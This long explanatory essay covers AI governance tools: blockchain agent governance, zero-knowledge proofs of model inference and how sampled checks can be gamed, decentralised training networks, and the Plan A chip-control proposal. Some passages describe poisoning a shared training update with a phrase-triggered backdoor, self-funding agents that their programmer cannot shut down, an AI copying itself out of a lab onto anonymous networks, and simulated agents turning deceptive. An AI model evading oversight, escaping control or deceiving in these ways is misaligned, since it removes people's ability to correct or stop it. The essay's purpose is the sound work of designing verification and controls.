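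Giving every registered agent one vote wouldn't solve the problem, because one owner can cheaply register many agents. According to Xiong and colleagues, 1 percent of the accounts holding agents on Ethereum own 58.5 percent of those agents. One vote per person would be fairer, but somebody would have to check that each voter is a real person, and governments issue most identity documents.

### The DAO and the return of human judgment

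Code can also be wrong without anyone buying votes. Xia and colleagues describe how Moonwell, a lending service, lost $1.78 million because of an error in how it received price information. An AI tool had helped with a related code change, though Moonwell didn't blame the AI's code for the loss.

The theft from The DAO in 2016 is the best-known case. The DAO was an investment fund that had raised about $150 million, and its investors were to vote on which projects to support. Its terms gave the code priority over any description of it in ordinary language. But the withdrawal program sent an investor's money before it reduced the investor's balance. The attacker wrote a program that requested another withdrawal each time it received a payment, and the fund kept paying because the balance hadn't changed.

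The stolen money had to stay in a separate account for about four weeks under the fund's rules. Ethereum's developers first planned to freeze it, but gave up after researchers found that this would expose the whole network to attack. They then wrote new software that moved the money to a contract from which investors could withdraw it. About 87 percent of the votes in an informal poll favoured the change, but the voters held only about 5 percent of Ethereum's currency.

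The change took effect on 20 July 2016, about a month after the theft, because most of the people who ran Ethereum's computers installed the new software. The vote alone did not make the change. Those who objected kept running the old version, now called Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed.

In November 2017 a user accidentally disabled a program that many Ethereum accounts relied on, locking up about $150 million. Developers proposed a similar rescue, but it had too little support, and the money is still stuck. No rule written in advance determined that one group of victims would get their money back and the other wouldn't.

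An AI agent's mistake may be harder to reverse than the theft from The DAO, whose money was still on the blockchain when the developers acted. If an agent had already spent that money on a cyberattack against a hospital, changing the account balances would not have repaired the damage to the hospital.

### Buterin's plan for Ethereum and AI

In a post on X in February 2026, Buterin gave Ethereum a fairly modest role in AI. He objected to racing to build human-level AI without asking where it should lead, and described four kinds of work. Developers could help people use AI privately, as with the anonymous payments he proposed with Crapis. Ethereum could handle payments, deposits and eventually disputes between agents, partly by using ERC-8004. People could use their own AI to check software and transactions instead of trusting a company's website. And AI could improve markets and collective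 decisions by doing the reading that people have no time for.

The second kind of work is meant to let many small AI services hire one another without all belonging to one company. This fits Buterin's wider aim of spreading power. To stop dangerous AI, he relies instead on liability and the soft pause.

Letting AI assistants vote for token holders might help with low turnout. A token holder could tell an assistant what matters to them, and the assistant could read every proposal and vote. This is still rare. Shen and colleagues found that only 10 of 855 projects combining AI and blockchains described agents taking part in governance. Voting through assistants wouldn't make token ownership more equal, and if most voters relied on the same two or three models, a flaw in one of them could swing the result.

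These systems are voluntary. A commenter on Crapis and Buterin's proposal doubted that society would allow anonymous agents to sell services to one another, and expected identity checks for both agents and users. A government could go further and require every agent that handles customers' money to register and put down a deposit. The blockchain could hold the deposits and record the registrations, but the government would still have to find the agents that hadn't registered.

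## Cryptographic proofs of what a model computed

A blockchain registry can list the model behind an AI agent, but the agent's owner could secretly run a cheaper or altered one. Users of an AI company's chatbot also get no evidence of which model wrote a reply. A zero-knowledge proof can supply that evidence while keeping the model's weights secret, and it doesn't need special chips. In November 2026, researchers from Anthropic and several universities released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that produces such proofs for a model with 400 billion weights. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), such proofs could also help verify that companies obey limits on the pace of AI development.

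### From a fingerprint to a proof

Suppose a hospital pays to use an approved diagnostic model and wants to know that each reply really came from it.

1. *Commit.* The company puts the weights through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint, and publishes the result. Changing a single weight would change the fingerprint.
2. *Answer.* The model answers the hospital's question using only whole numbers. AI chips normally round decimals, and the rounding can depend on the order in which they add them, so the same question might give two different results.
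3. *Write equations.* Software turns the calculation into equations that link the weights, the question and the reply. For functions that are awkward to write this way, such as exponentials, it uses a table of permitted inputs and outputs.
4. *Prove.* The software produces a proof that some set of weights matches the fingerprint and satisfies every equation.
5. *Check.* The hospital's computer checks the proof against the fingerprint, the question and the reply. It needs neither the weights nor an AI chip.
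6. *Record.* A public blockchain stores the model's fingerprint and the result of the check.

The blockchain shows everyone the same fingerprint, so the company can't give one to an auditor and another to the hospital. ERC-8004's validation registry could hold the results, if someone launches the registry. But the hospital must also know that the fingerprint belongs to the approved model. Ticong points out in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that customers need to get the fingerprint from a trusted party other than the company they are checking. An auditor or a regulator could sign the fingerprint.

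### Checking a sum without adding it up

Most of the work in a language model consists of long sums. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the sumcheck protocol, which lets the hospital check such a sum without doing all the additions. Suppose the company has committed to the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7 and claims that they add up to 17. They are the values of this formula when x and y are each 0 or 1:

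f(x, y) = 3 − x + 2y + 3xy

- The company adds the two values of y together and sends the result, 8 + x. The hospital puts in 0 and 1 and confirms that 8 + 9 = 17. It then picks a random number, say x = 4, which gives 12.
- The company sends the formula for x = 4, which is −1 + 14y. The hospital confirms that −1 + 13 = 12 and picks another random number, say y = 3, which gives 41.
- The company uses its commitment to prove that f(4, 3) really is 41.

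If the four numbers didn't add up to 17, the company would have to send a false formula in the first round. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula would almost certainly give the wrong value at the hospital's random number. The company would then have to lie again in the next round, and eventually it would have to lie about the numbers it had committed to, and the check against those numbers would fail.

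Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. The company's software can also derive the random numbers from a fingerprint of its own messages, which lets it produce the whole proof without the hospital taking part.

These proofs use remainders instead of ordinary numbers, much as 10 + 5 makes 3 on a clock face. Someone could therefore cheat by replacing a number with another that has the same remainder. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a proof system with about 2.1 billion possible remainders. The system prevents this cheating by also proving that no number in the calculation is large enough to wrap around.

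### FlashProve and Sable

FlashProve and Sable are among the most capable systems whose developers have published both code and measurements. Speeds are given in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
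| Proving speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | About 44 tokens per second |
| Proof size | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| GPU time compared with ordinary running | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The FlashProve figures come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). FlashProve can handle a model as large as Maverick partly because Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its weights for each token.

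Proving has become much faster. In 2024 the zkLLM system needed 803 seconds to prove 2,048 tokens from a model with 13 billion weights. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that another earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Maverick, and that FlashProve can do the same in about nine seconds. The company Attestable reports proving 53 to 77 tokens per second on a different model but hasn't published its code.

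A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including where it stops and any random word choices. But each proof reveals a little about the model, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve keeps the weights secret, but it can't check random choices, and a reply the company has cut short still passes. By default it checks only one token per request, though checking every token in the reply was no slower in Anthropic's tests.

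The switch to whole numbers causes trouble for honest companies too, because they would have to serve the whole-number version of a model to use exact proofs. Ticong reports that Anthropic's researchers checked 192 replies from the ordinary version of Maverick against the whole-number version, and none matched the whole-number version's first choice at every token. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the original 86 percent of the time, so a regulator who had tested only the original would need to test the new version.

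### The price of a proved answer

FlashProve's GPU takes about 9.3 seconds to prove 1,024 tokens. That is 72 times as long as ordinary processing, which therefore takes about 0.13 seconds of GPU time. The ordinary processing here is reading a prompt. Writing a reply takes longer per token, so the gap would be smaller for a normal conversation.

The customer may have to wait longer than 9.3 seconds for a proof. FlashProve reaches its best speed by handling 24 requests together, which takes almost four minutes, according to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026). A single request takes about a minute. The hospital could read the reply at once and check it later, but a machine that must not act without a proof would have to wait.

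Cryptographic proofs of what a model computed now seem affordable for occasional, important answers, although IFP judged in 2025 that they were far too expensive for AI, which involves much more data than blockchains do. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, which a hospital could afford for a diagnosis. But a company answering a billion questions a day would pay $64 million a day at that rate. In June 2026, the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* described proof systems for language models as early-stage and no replacement for ordinary high-volume services.

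### Proving a test result

The same method can show that a secret model passed a test. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024) proposed this for small models, along with a way for users to check that later answers came from the same model.

A developer who knows the test questions in advance can train the model to answer them. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the auditor therefore starts by choosing only the type of test and the passing score. The developer then commits to the model's weights before the auditor reveals the questions. Finally, the developer proves the model's score without showing the auditor the weights or the training data.

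Proving the main calculations for a 512-token text took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, and checking the proof took less than half a second. At that speed, one GPU could prove the calculations for a test of 1,000 such texts in about 36 hours, which is practical before a model's release. The actual time would be longer because the measurements don't include every part of a complete proof.

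### The reference training run

Proving how a developer trained a model is much harder, because the proof has to cover every adjustment to the weights. Xia, Xu and Wang report that proving one step of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. With the same overhead, proving the reference training run on its own 50,000 chips would take:

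58 days × 1,000 = 58,000 days, or about 159 years

To finish the proof in 58 days, the developer would need 50 million chips, about three times the world's stock at the end of 2025. FlashProve takes 72 times as long to prove an ordinary answer as the model takes to produce it. Even at that ratio, proving the training run would take the original cluster more than 11 years.

A thousandfold overhead is probably optimistic for full training. The figure comes from a less compute-intensive form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged, so the developer can commit to those weights once and reuse the commitment. In full training, almost every weight changes at every step. Liang and colleagues think proving the whole process would take a prohibitive amount of computation, so they prove the finished model's score instead. IFP's judgement still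 holds for training.

A full proof would have a big advantage over signed meters on the chips because it would cover training from the random starting weights to the published fingerprint. The developer couldn't lower the compute total by leaving 20,000 chips off a list. The proof still wouldn't count compute used to prepare the training data. If a much larger model had written that data, the developer would need a separate proof for that model.

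### Random samples

A company can cut the cost by proving only a sample of its answers. Suppose it publishes a fingerprint of each day's replies, and an auditor then picks one in every thousand for a FlashProve proof. At 72 times the normal GPU time, this adds about 7 percent to the company's computing bill. If the company had used a cheaper model for 5 percent of its replies, the chance that 100 random checks would expose it is:

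1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.994, or 99.4 percent

Sampling is therefore good at catching a company that cheats regularly to save money, but the same 100 checks would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a single dangerous reply among a million.

Training has the same problem. If a run has 100,000 steps and each proof takes a thousand times as long as the step, proving 100 random steps doubles the compute required. Checking those 100 steps would probably expose a developer who had faked 5 percent of the run, but it would have only a 1 percent chance of exposing one who had faked ten steps.

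*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applies sampling within a single answer by proving only some of the model's layers. The tests included a Llama model with 70 billion weights, though the researchers ran it only once. That model has 80 layers, so proving eight at random would catch a change to one layer only 10 percent of the time. The company also must not control which layers are chosen. If its own fingerprint determines the choice, it can keep making harmless changes to the fingerprinted data until the sample misses the altered layer. Choosing the layers with a random number published after the fingerprint, for example on a public blockchain, would prevent this.

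Other methods are faster still but reveal more. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the server fingerprints all the intermediate results in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals a sample of them. Proving the same model's answer with zkLLM took 388 seconds. But the server must also reveal the weights used in the sampled calculations, so a company with a secret model would reveal a little more of it with every check. *TOPLOC* stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens and detected every swapped model in its tests, but the checker needs a copy of the model.

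### Trusting the chip maker instead

Attestation from trusted hardware takes far less computation than a full proof, because the chip runs the model almost as usual. FlexHEG's designers want their whole device to add only 1 or 2 percent to the cost of a data centre, whereas FlashProve multiplies GPU time by at least 70.

AI companies already have their own reasons to develop attestation. Anthropic has studied servers that must prove they are trustworthy before they can read customers' data or a model's weights. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, the design uses a security chip to measure each stage of the server's start-up, and a separate server releases the decryption keys only if the measurements are correct.

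The customer then has to trust the chip maker, and according to noze, Nvidia says the H100's security features don't cover sophisticated physical attacks. With a cryptographic proof, a dishonest company's engineers could not forge a reply from the approved model even if they took every chip apart.

The proof software can have bugs. FlashProve's designers used Lean to prove that their method is secure, and wrote two checkers, a slow one in Lean and a fast one in C++. The two agreed on every test proof, but Infobae notes that the fast one has no formal guarantee.

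For now, attestation seems the better choice for routine use, with full proofs reserved for a random sample or for very important answers. That could change quickly. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes it as increasingly plausible that, in the coming years, proofs could be produced as fast as a leading model writes its answers.

### A correct calculation can still be dangerous

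A proof shows which computation ran, not whether its result was safe. If the hospital's approved model recommends a fatal dose, the proof will still be valid, because the model did recommend it. The proof will also be valid if someone uses an approved model to design a weapon. A rule against dangerous answers would have to define "dangerous" precisely enough to turn into equations, and provable contracts face the same difficulty.

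A company also can't prove that it ran nothing else. Razzaq lists a possible use of FlashProve as checking that chips are answering users' requests, which could let data centres stay open during a pause in training. But if a data centre proved that its replies used 60 percent of its computing capacity, inspectors or meters on the chips would still be needed to determine whether the rest was idle or training a forbidden model. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey by a self-described non-expert, David (in Somerville) (2026) concludes that the technical tools for this aren't ready. A treaty signed today would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites.

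A company can also decline to produce proofs. Customers who pay for an expensive model have a reason to demand them, and a company that suspects a hacker has altered its servers might use them internally. But a user who wants an unapproved model has no reason to ask for proof of approval. Razzaq mentions regulators who require companies to serve only approved models. Such a regulator would have to keep the list of approved fingerprints and penalise companies that sent replies without a valid proof.

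## Training and running AI on networks without an owner

A regulator can penalise a company that serves an unapproved model, but some developers want to build models without relying on any one company. They pool chips from many owners over the internet and often pay those owners in cryptocurrency. In principle, such a network has no operator for a court to fine and no single data centre for an inspector to visit. This suits people who build on public blockchains to stop any one party from taking control, but it conflicts with the aim of people who design chip rules so that someone can stop a dangerous computation.

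Large companies also spread training over several sites, partly because five gigawatts of power is hard to find in one place, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from community training over the internet. A company with ten data centres still has a legal address, so a state can still enforce rules against it.

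### How strangers train one model

Covenant-72B is a language model with 72 billion weights, which the company Covenant AI released in March 2026. Its training ran through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for AI work in a token called TAO. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a cycle that took about 21 minutes:

1. Each participant, or peer, has a full copy of the model on at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. The peer trains it alone for 20 minutes on an assigned share of the text.
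2. The peer's software works out how much each weight has changed. From every block of 4,096 changes it uploads the 64 largest, in rounded form, and carries the rest over to later rounds.
3. A validator tests a sample of the uploads by applying each one to the model and measuring whether the model predicts text better. If an update helps more with random text than with the peer's assigned text, the peer gets a negative score, because it may have copied someone else's work.
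4. The validator chooses up to 20 updates. Every peer downloads them, averages them and starts the next round from the same new model.
5. The blockchain pays peers in tokens according to their scores.

At least 70 peers contributed over the run, with an average of 16.9 per round. Anyone with the hardware could join without giving a name.

The validator measures how well the model predicts, which is little evidence that an update is safe. A peer could submit an update that improved the model's predictions but also taught it to recommend a fraudulent website whenever a certain phrase appeared. Averaging the updates would dilute the attack. Covenant AI also scaled them so that no single one could dominate, but several colluding peers might still succeed.

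### Why slow connections limit training

Chips training a model in a data centre exchange updates several times a second. Pluralis Research, a company that develops methods for training AI over the internet, estimates in *Decentralized Training Looms* that internet connections are 100 to 1,000 times slower than those inside a data centre. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek V3 in the ordinary way over home connections would take about 5,000 years, nearly all of it spent waiting for data.

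Covenant AI reduced the traffic by having peers exchange updates after every 30 training steps instead of every step, and by compressing what they sent. Each change in an update takes 14 bits, 2 for its value and 12 for its position in the block. An uncompressed update would use 32 bits for every weight:

(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) = 146

Together, the two measures cut the traffic by a factor of about 4,400. Each update is still about 2 gigabytes, and a peer may have to download 19 per round, or 37 gigabytes in total. Lidin and colleagues report that the exchange took 70 seconds with downloads limited to 500 megabits per second, but downloading 37 gigabytes at that speed would take ten minutes. The peers probably had connections of several gigabits per second, which are common in data centres but rare in homes.

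These methods also waste some computation. With one widely used method, splitting the work among eight groups of chips has the same effect as losing a third of the compute. Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 groups would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to train an equally good model.

Pluralis splits a model among participants so that they don't each need to hold all of it. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agora* (unrelated to the AGORA database of AI laws) how the company trained Pluralis-8B in May and June 2026. They divided the model into seven stages, and each graphics card held only one. Other computers passed the intermediate results for each piece of text from stage to stage, compressed about a hundredfold. Over 40 days, contributors came and went, using 330 machines in total, most with consumer graphics cards. For each unit of computing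 power, the network processed 63 percent as much text as a cluster of H100s would have.

### The largest runs so far

A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per weight for each token of text. For Covenant-72B, which trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, that gives:

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion = about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

The table compares four training runs with Grok 4's, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The figure for Consilience uses the same rule of thumb.

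| Model and developer | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of Grok 4's compute | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | 0.01% | Approved participants |
| Consilience, Nous Research | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 0.06% | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B, Covenant AI | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 0.1% | Anyone with eight B200s |
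| Pluralis-8B, Pluralis Research | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | 0.006% | Anyone with a suitable card, up to 60 at a time |

In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander gives the same figure of about 0.1 percent for the largest successful run and points out that even this run used specialised AI chips.

0G Labs (2026) disputes the record, saying it trained a model with 107 billion weights in July 2025 using technology it developed with China Mobile. But its announcement doesn't give the amount of training text, which also affects how much compute a run takes. With 100 billion tokens, for example, the run would have used only about a seventh of Covenant-72B's compute. In March 2026 the company began training the model again in public.

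Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, slightly above the 65.6 percent of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Consilience scored 24.2 percent, about the same as guessing. In *ImportAI 449*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thinks users would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026.

The reference training run is far beyond these networks. From the amount of text its peers processed in each round, Covenant AI's network averaged about 7 × 10^16 FLOP per second, roughly a 295th of the reference cluster's speed:

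58 days × 295 = about 17,000 days, or 47 years

Epoch AI found that the compute used in decentralised training runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest centralised runs. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. The biggest decentralised runs in Epoch AI's December 2025 analysis used up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Another year of twentyfold growth would have raised the record to about 10^25 FLOP, but none of the 2026 runs in the table comes close to that.

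Recruiting enough chips may be harder than connecting them. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second at its peak. Epoch AI calculates that an AI network of that size could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, a fifth of the reference run. Payment could attract more chips. Bitcoin pays its miners, who own about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI still thinks the networks are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

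These networks can do more if they start from a finished model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that score best. Most of the work is generating attempts, which each machine can do alone. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to improve an existing model with 32 billion weights, but it trained the successor, INTELLECT-3, on centralised hardware. A network could also download a strong open-weight model and add a dangerous skill, using far less compute than the original developer did.

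### The people behind the networks

Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the Pluralis-8B run "was not decentralized". Pluralis ran a gatekeeping service that checked each machine's hardware and software, assigned it a stage of the model and gave it a temporary credential. The company could remove a machine by not renewing its credential, much as a regulator could let a chip's operating licence expire. Only Pluralis's own machines held the first and last stages or averaged the weights. No contributor held the whole model, but Pluralis could assemble it because it had machines in every stage. A court could have stopped the run quickly by ordering Pluralis to end it.

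Bittensor also has a central authority. According to CVJ.CH's *Bittensor und TAO*, the Opentensor Foundation controls the process that approves new entries on Bittensor's blockchain. The network therefore lacks the main protection of a public blockchain. It consists of more than 128 markets called subnets, each for a particular AI task, and each subnet's owner sets its rules.

Covenant AI later left Bittensor after a dispute over control of the network. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of never giving up that control and of selling tokens to pressure the company. Bittensor's token, TAO, fell 15 percent.

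Teutonic replaced Covenant AI's system on the same subnet in April 2026. It pays the subnet's entire reward to whoever has submitted the best model so far, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live*. Its developer promised a model with a trillion weights. TAO Daily's *Teutonic SN3 is cooking a 24B looped transformer* later described training a model with 24 billion, a third as many as Covenant-72B has.

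### Running models, and agents that hold their own keys

Running a trained model over the internet is much easier than training one, because a single server can answer a request alone. Chutes, a Bittensor subnet, sells this service. BTC-ECHO's *Anthropic-Gründer horcht auf* reports that the asset manager Grayscale described Chutes as the leading provider on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models.

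An AI agent could pay for such a service with money that no person controls. Suppose a programmer writes an agent that translates documents for a fee and starts it inside trusted hardware on a rented server. The agent generates its private key there, and an attestation shows customers that the program has no function for revealing the key. Payments go to a blockchain account that only this key controls, and the agent uses them to pay its rent. It could also rent a second server, check that server's attestation and start a copy of itself there. The programmer could then neither take the money nor shut down both copies.

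The lack of an off switch makes the agent's promises more believable. A customer who pays for a year of translations needn't worry that the programmer will disappear with the money. A government that dislikes certain documents can't make the programmer block them, because the programmer has no way to change the agent. For the same reason, the programmer couldn't stop an agent that turned out to be running a fraud.

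Such an agent is still less independent than it seems. Each server's owner can unplug the server and might be able to extract the key from the hardware. Customers also rely on the chip maker to vouch for the hardware, and the chip maker could stop. The agent will also stop running if it can't pay rent for its servers.

Ruan's proposed judicial branch could suspend an agent's payments, and agents would have a legal identity as businesses. To support such oversight, Ruan cites a simulated economy in which 31.4 percent of agents became deceptive during crises and built up wealth 234 percent faster than honest ones. Cutting off funds would stop an agent that kept its money in Ruan's system, but not one with savings elsewhere.

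### Concentrated power and escape from control

BTC-ECHO reports that Clark calls decentralised training a "political technology", a way for people outside the largest technology companies to take part in building AI. Buterin's worry about concentrated power is also a reason to favour it. Another argument is practical. Alexander notes that the future of open-weight models depends on a few Chinese companies that spend billions and give the results away. If those companies stopped, by choice or on their government's orders, a network with members in many countries might keep producing such models.

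But a network without an owner can resist justified orders as well as unjust ones. A company can withdraw its chatbot if it discovers a dangerous ability, whereas Covenant AI has published its model's weights and can't recall the copies people make. Pluralis hopes to build networks from which nobody can extract a model's weights, so that contributors can share the model's income. An inspector could question such a model but couldn't examine its weights, and no single participant could delete it. An AI system that copied itself out of a laboratory might also pay an anonymous network to keep it running.

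The networks run at 0.1 percent of frontier compute, so they do little to balance the power of the largest companies and can't train the most dangerous models from scratch. Both the hopes and the fears about them are therefore somewhat premature. But a network large enough to compete with the largest companies could also train a model that governments had forbidden those companies to train.

### Whether chip rules would still bind

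Covenant-72B's peers used data centre chips, so a rule built into those chips would apply whoever owned them. If their B200s had contained Buterin's lock, a single missing signature would have stopped the run. A chip rule has an advantage over a law here, because a court would have to identify owners who never gave their names. But during a soft pause, the owners of older chips without the lock could earn tokens by renting them to a network.

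FlexHEG could count operations across many owners if each update carried a signed log of the chips that had contributed to it. A peer couldn't leave out the log, because the guarantee processor would block 37 gigabytes of unexplained data as suspicious. But a cap of 10^26 FLOP would not have affected Covenant-72B, which used about half a percent of that. A cap low enough to stop it would also have stopped DeepSeek V3, which used about seven times as much compute.

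Governments have some legal power over these networks too. Covenant-72B's peers exchanged their updates through Cloudflare, an American company that must obey court orders. Alexander puts the price of an H100 at $40,000, so a server with eight newer chips is probably worth more than $300,000. An owner who ignored a ban could lose a lot if officials could trace the server.

Consumer graphics cards are harder to control because neither Buterin's lock nor flexHEG would cover them. They can already train small models cheaply. In September 2026 Chutes announced a training run on consumer cards that produced a model with 8 billion weights for $6,500, according to BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026).

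The reference run would need vastly more of them. Pluralis-8B's network averaged about 8.9 × 10^15 FLOP per second with roughly 105 cards, including 44 of the company's own. Matching the reference cluster would take:

2 × 10^19 ÷ (8.9 × 10^15) × 105 = about 240,000 cards

The real number would probably be several times higher, because larger networks waste more work. Recruiting that many owners in secret would be very difficult, but a network that paid well could recruit openly in a country that allowed it. Other governments could try to block the token payments or restrict the cards. Plan A, a proposal for state control of AI chips, provides for limits on both consumer hardware and new open-weight models.

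## State control of AI chips: the Plan A proposal

Plan A would put almost all of the world's AI chips under rules that the United States and China agree on and enforce together. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published the plan in July 2026 as a year-by-year story. The group is best known for AI 2027, a scenario in which a race to build superintelligence ends badly. *AI 2040*, the post that announced Plan A, describes the new story as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the two governments act in time to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

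### Why governments look to chips

Girish Sastry and colleagues made the best-known case for compute governance in 2024. A large cluster is easy to detect, since it fills a building and can draw as much power as a town. Officials can count its chips and work out what they could be used to train. They can also withhold chips from a buyer, because chips can't be downloaded like software. Only a few firms know how to make the chips.

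*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce an international AI agreement, describes two bottlenecks besides the ones at Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and no other company can match TSMC at advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor. Inspectors could compare these companies' records. If the memory makers shipped enough for ten million chips but the chip makers reported only nine million, the companies would have to explain the difference.

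According to the survey, secret factories for leading AI chips are infeasible today because they would be too large and complex. The survey also proposes that a factory should have to stop production if inspectors can't track its output.

### From the factory to the data centre

Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of Plan A but speaks only for himself, lists its chip rules in Astral Codex Ten:

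- Factories that make AI chips register with their government and accept inspections.
- Companies that buy the chips, such as Google, do the same and need permission to resell them.
- Data centres register, accept inspections and protect themselves against hackers.
- Data centres that train AI publish basic facts, such as the size of each training run, and must be able to prove what code they are running.
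- Eventually, cryptographic software in the chips lets either the United States or China halt them at any time.

In the reference training run, the developer would publish the figure of 10^26 FLOP, and either government could stop all 50,000 chips on any of the 58 days.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments would begin by telling chip makers to sell only to licensed customers and by tracing the chips already in use. They would then move those chips to licensed data centres, which the other side's inspectors could visit. Alexander expects the monitoring equipment to take one or two years to develop. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo estimates that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

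The two countries would each regulate their own companies, without a world regulator, and would together raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they would pause development when AI was about as capable as the best human experts, and use that AI for safety research. Other countries that joined would receive data centres and access to AI but would have little say over the rules.

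Phones and laptops would be exempt at first, because training one leading model would take 5 to 10 percent of all those in the world. If yearly production seemed likely to double from its present level, governments could cap it and let companies trade permits, or require that new consumer chips be unable to train AI. Alexander expects production to double by the mid-2030s at current growth rates.

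| Rule | Part that rests on law | Part that rests on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and inspection | All of it | None, though location checks could help |
| Public reports of training runs | The duty to report | Devices that check the reports |
| Halting chips | The duty to install the control | The halt itself |
| Limits on consumer hardware | Caps and permits | Chips redesigned so that they can't train AI |
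| No new open-weight models after 2030 | All of it | None |

Hardware matters most for the halt, which has to work even after the other government has stopped cooperating. Buterin's soft pause relies on three international bodies, whereas Plan A gives the rival government control of the switch. Kokotajlo also suggests a cruder method, in which the United States builds new data centres in Mongolia and China builds them in Canada. Each side could then destroy the other's chips without killing anyone and, he hopes, without starting a world war.

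### Chips that stay hidden

The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most are in enormous data centres, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would reveal many of the others. Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the untraced 1.5 percent would be about 30,000. Those chips could finish the reference run in 97 days.

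But by the time of a deal, a run of that size would produce a model far behind the leading ones. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with 1.5 percent of a country's compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

The 98.5 percent figure looks optimistic. Epoch AI's estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China has a range more than 40 times as wide as the 30,000 chips that Plan A would allow China to hide. Customer records are least reliable for smuggled chips, since a shell company's purchase looks like any other. Inspectors with access to Chinese data centres would learn much more than Epoch AI can, but they would still need the help of a government that might be hiding chips from them.

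### If the deal breaks down

Plan A slows AI down but lets the number of chips keep growing. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review, quotes a passage that caps the growth of compute production at fourfold a year and gives the United States a limit of 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. Together, those chips could complete the reference run in 50 seconds:

5 × 10^9 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP per second

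10^26 FLOP ÷ (2 × 10^24 FLOP per second) = 50 seconds

Tom Davidson calls this stockpile dry tinder. If the deal collapsed, the race would resume with far more compute than before. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* also describes a similar stockpile of algorithms. Companies would have to publish their new algorithms, and the countries in the deal would decide which ones were too dangerous to use. A country that left the deal could start using the forbidden ones at once.

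Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side can destroy the chips the other has added since the deal. A sympathetic reviewer is unsure whether this would work, but is less worried about how fast a renewed race would go, because by then researchers should know more about making AI safe, which would partly offset the danger.

One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement would avoid the stockpile by heavily restricting the supply of chips and letting algorithms improve, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years. That seems safer if the deal fails, but might also make failure more likely, because countries would get less economic growth from taking part. Alexander expects any deal to weaken with time, and mentions New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026.

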